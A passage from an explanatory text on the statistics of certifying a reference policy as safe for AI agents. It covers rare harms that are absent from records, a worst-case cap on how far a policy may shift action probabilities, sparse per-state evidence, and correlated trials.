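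Rare harms are usually absent from the record. If a baseline causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 records don't include one. Laroche and colleagues found a similar gap even in large sets of records, where some actions appeared only once or twice because the old policy rarely took them.

The cap of Prinster and colleagues gives some protection here because it includes an imaginary worst-case record. With 1,000 harmless records and a 5% target, the exact version of the method can't make any action more than about 53 times as likely as under the reference policy. A disastrous action that the reference policy takes once in a million decisions could therefore happen at most about once in 19,000. But with a target below one in 1,001, the imaginary record alone puts the estimated risk above the target, and the method can't certify even the reference policy.

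The 3/n figure is also an average over the situations in the record. If 1,000 harmless trials are spread evenly over 100 kinds of state, each kind has only 10, and a harm rate of up to 26% is still possible in any one of them. A baseline that must be harmless in every state needs enough trials in each kind of state.

Trials whose outcomes depend on a shared cause provide less evidence than their number suggests. A thousand robotaxis that wait safely for confirmation on an ordinary day provide almost no evidence about whether waiting is safe during a city-wide power cut. Records of the old policy also leave out states that only a new agent's actions could produce, such as a half-finished database migration, so the designer has to test the baseline from those states too.
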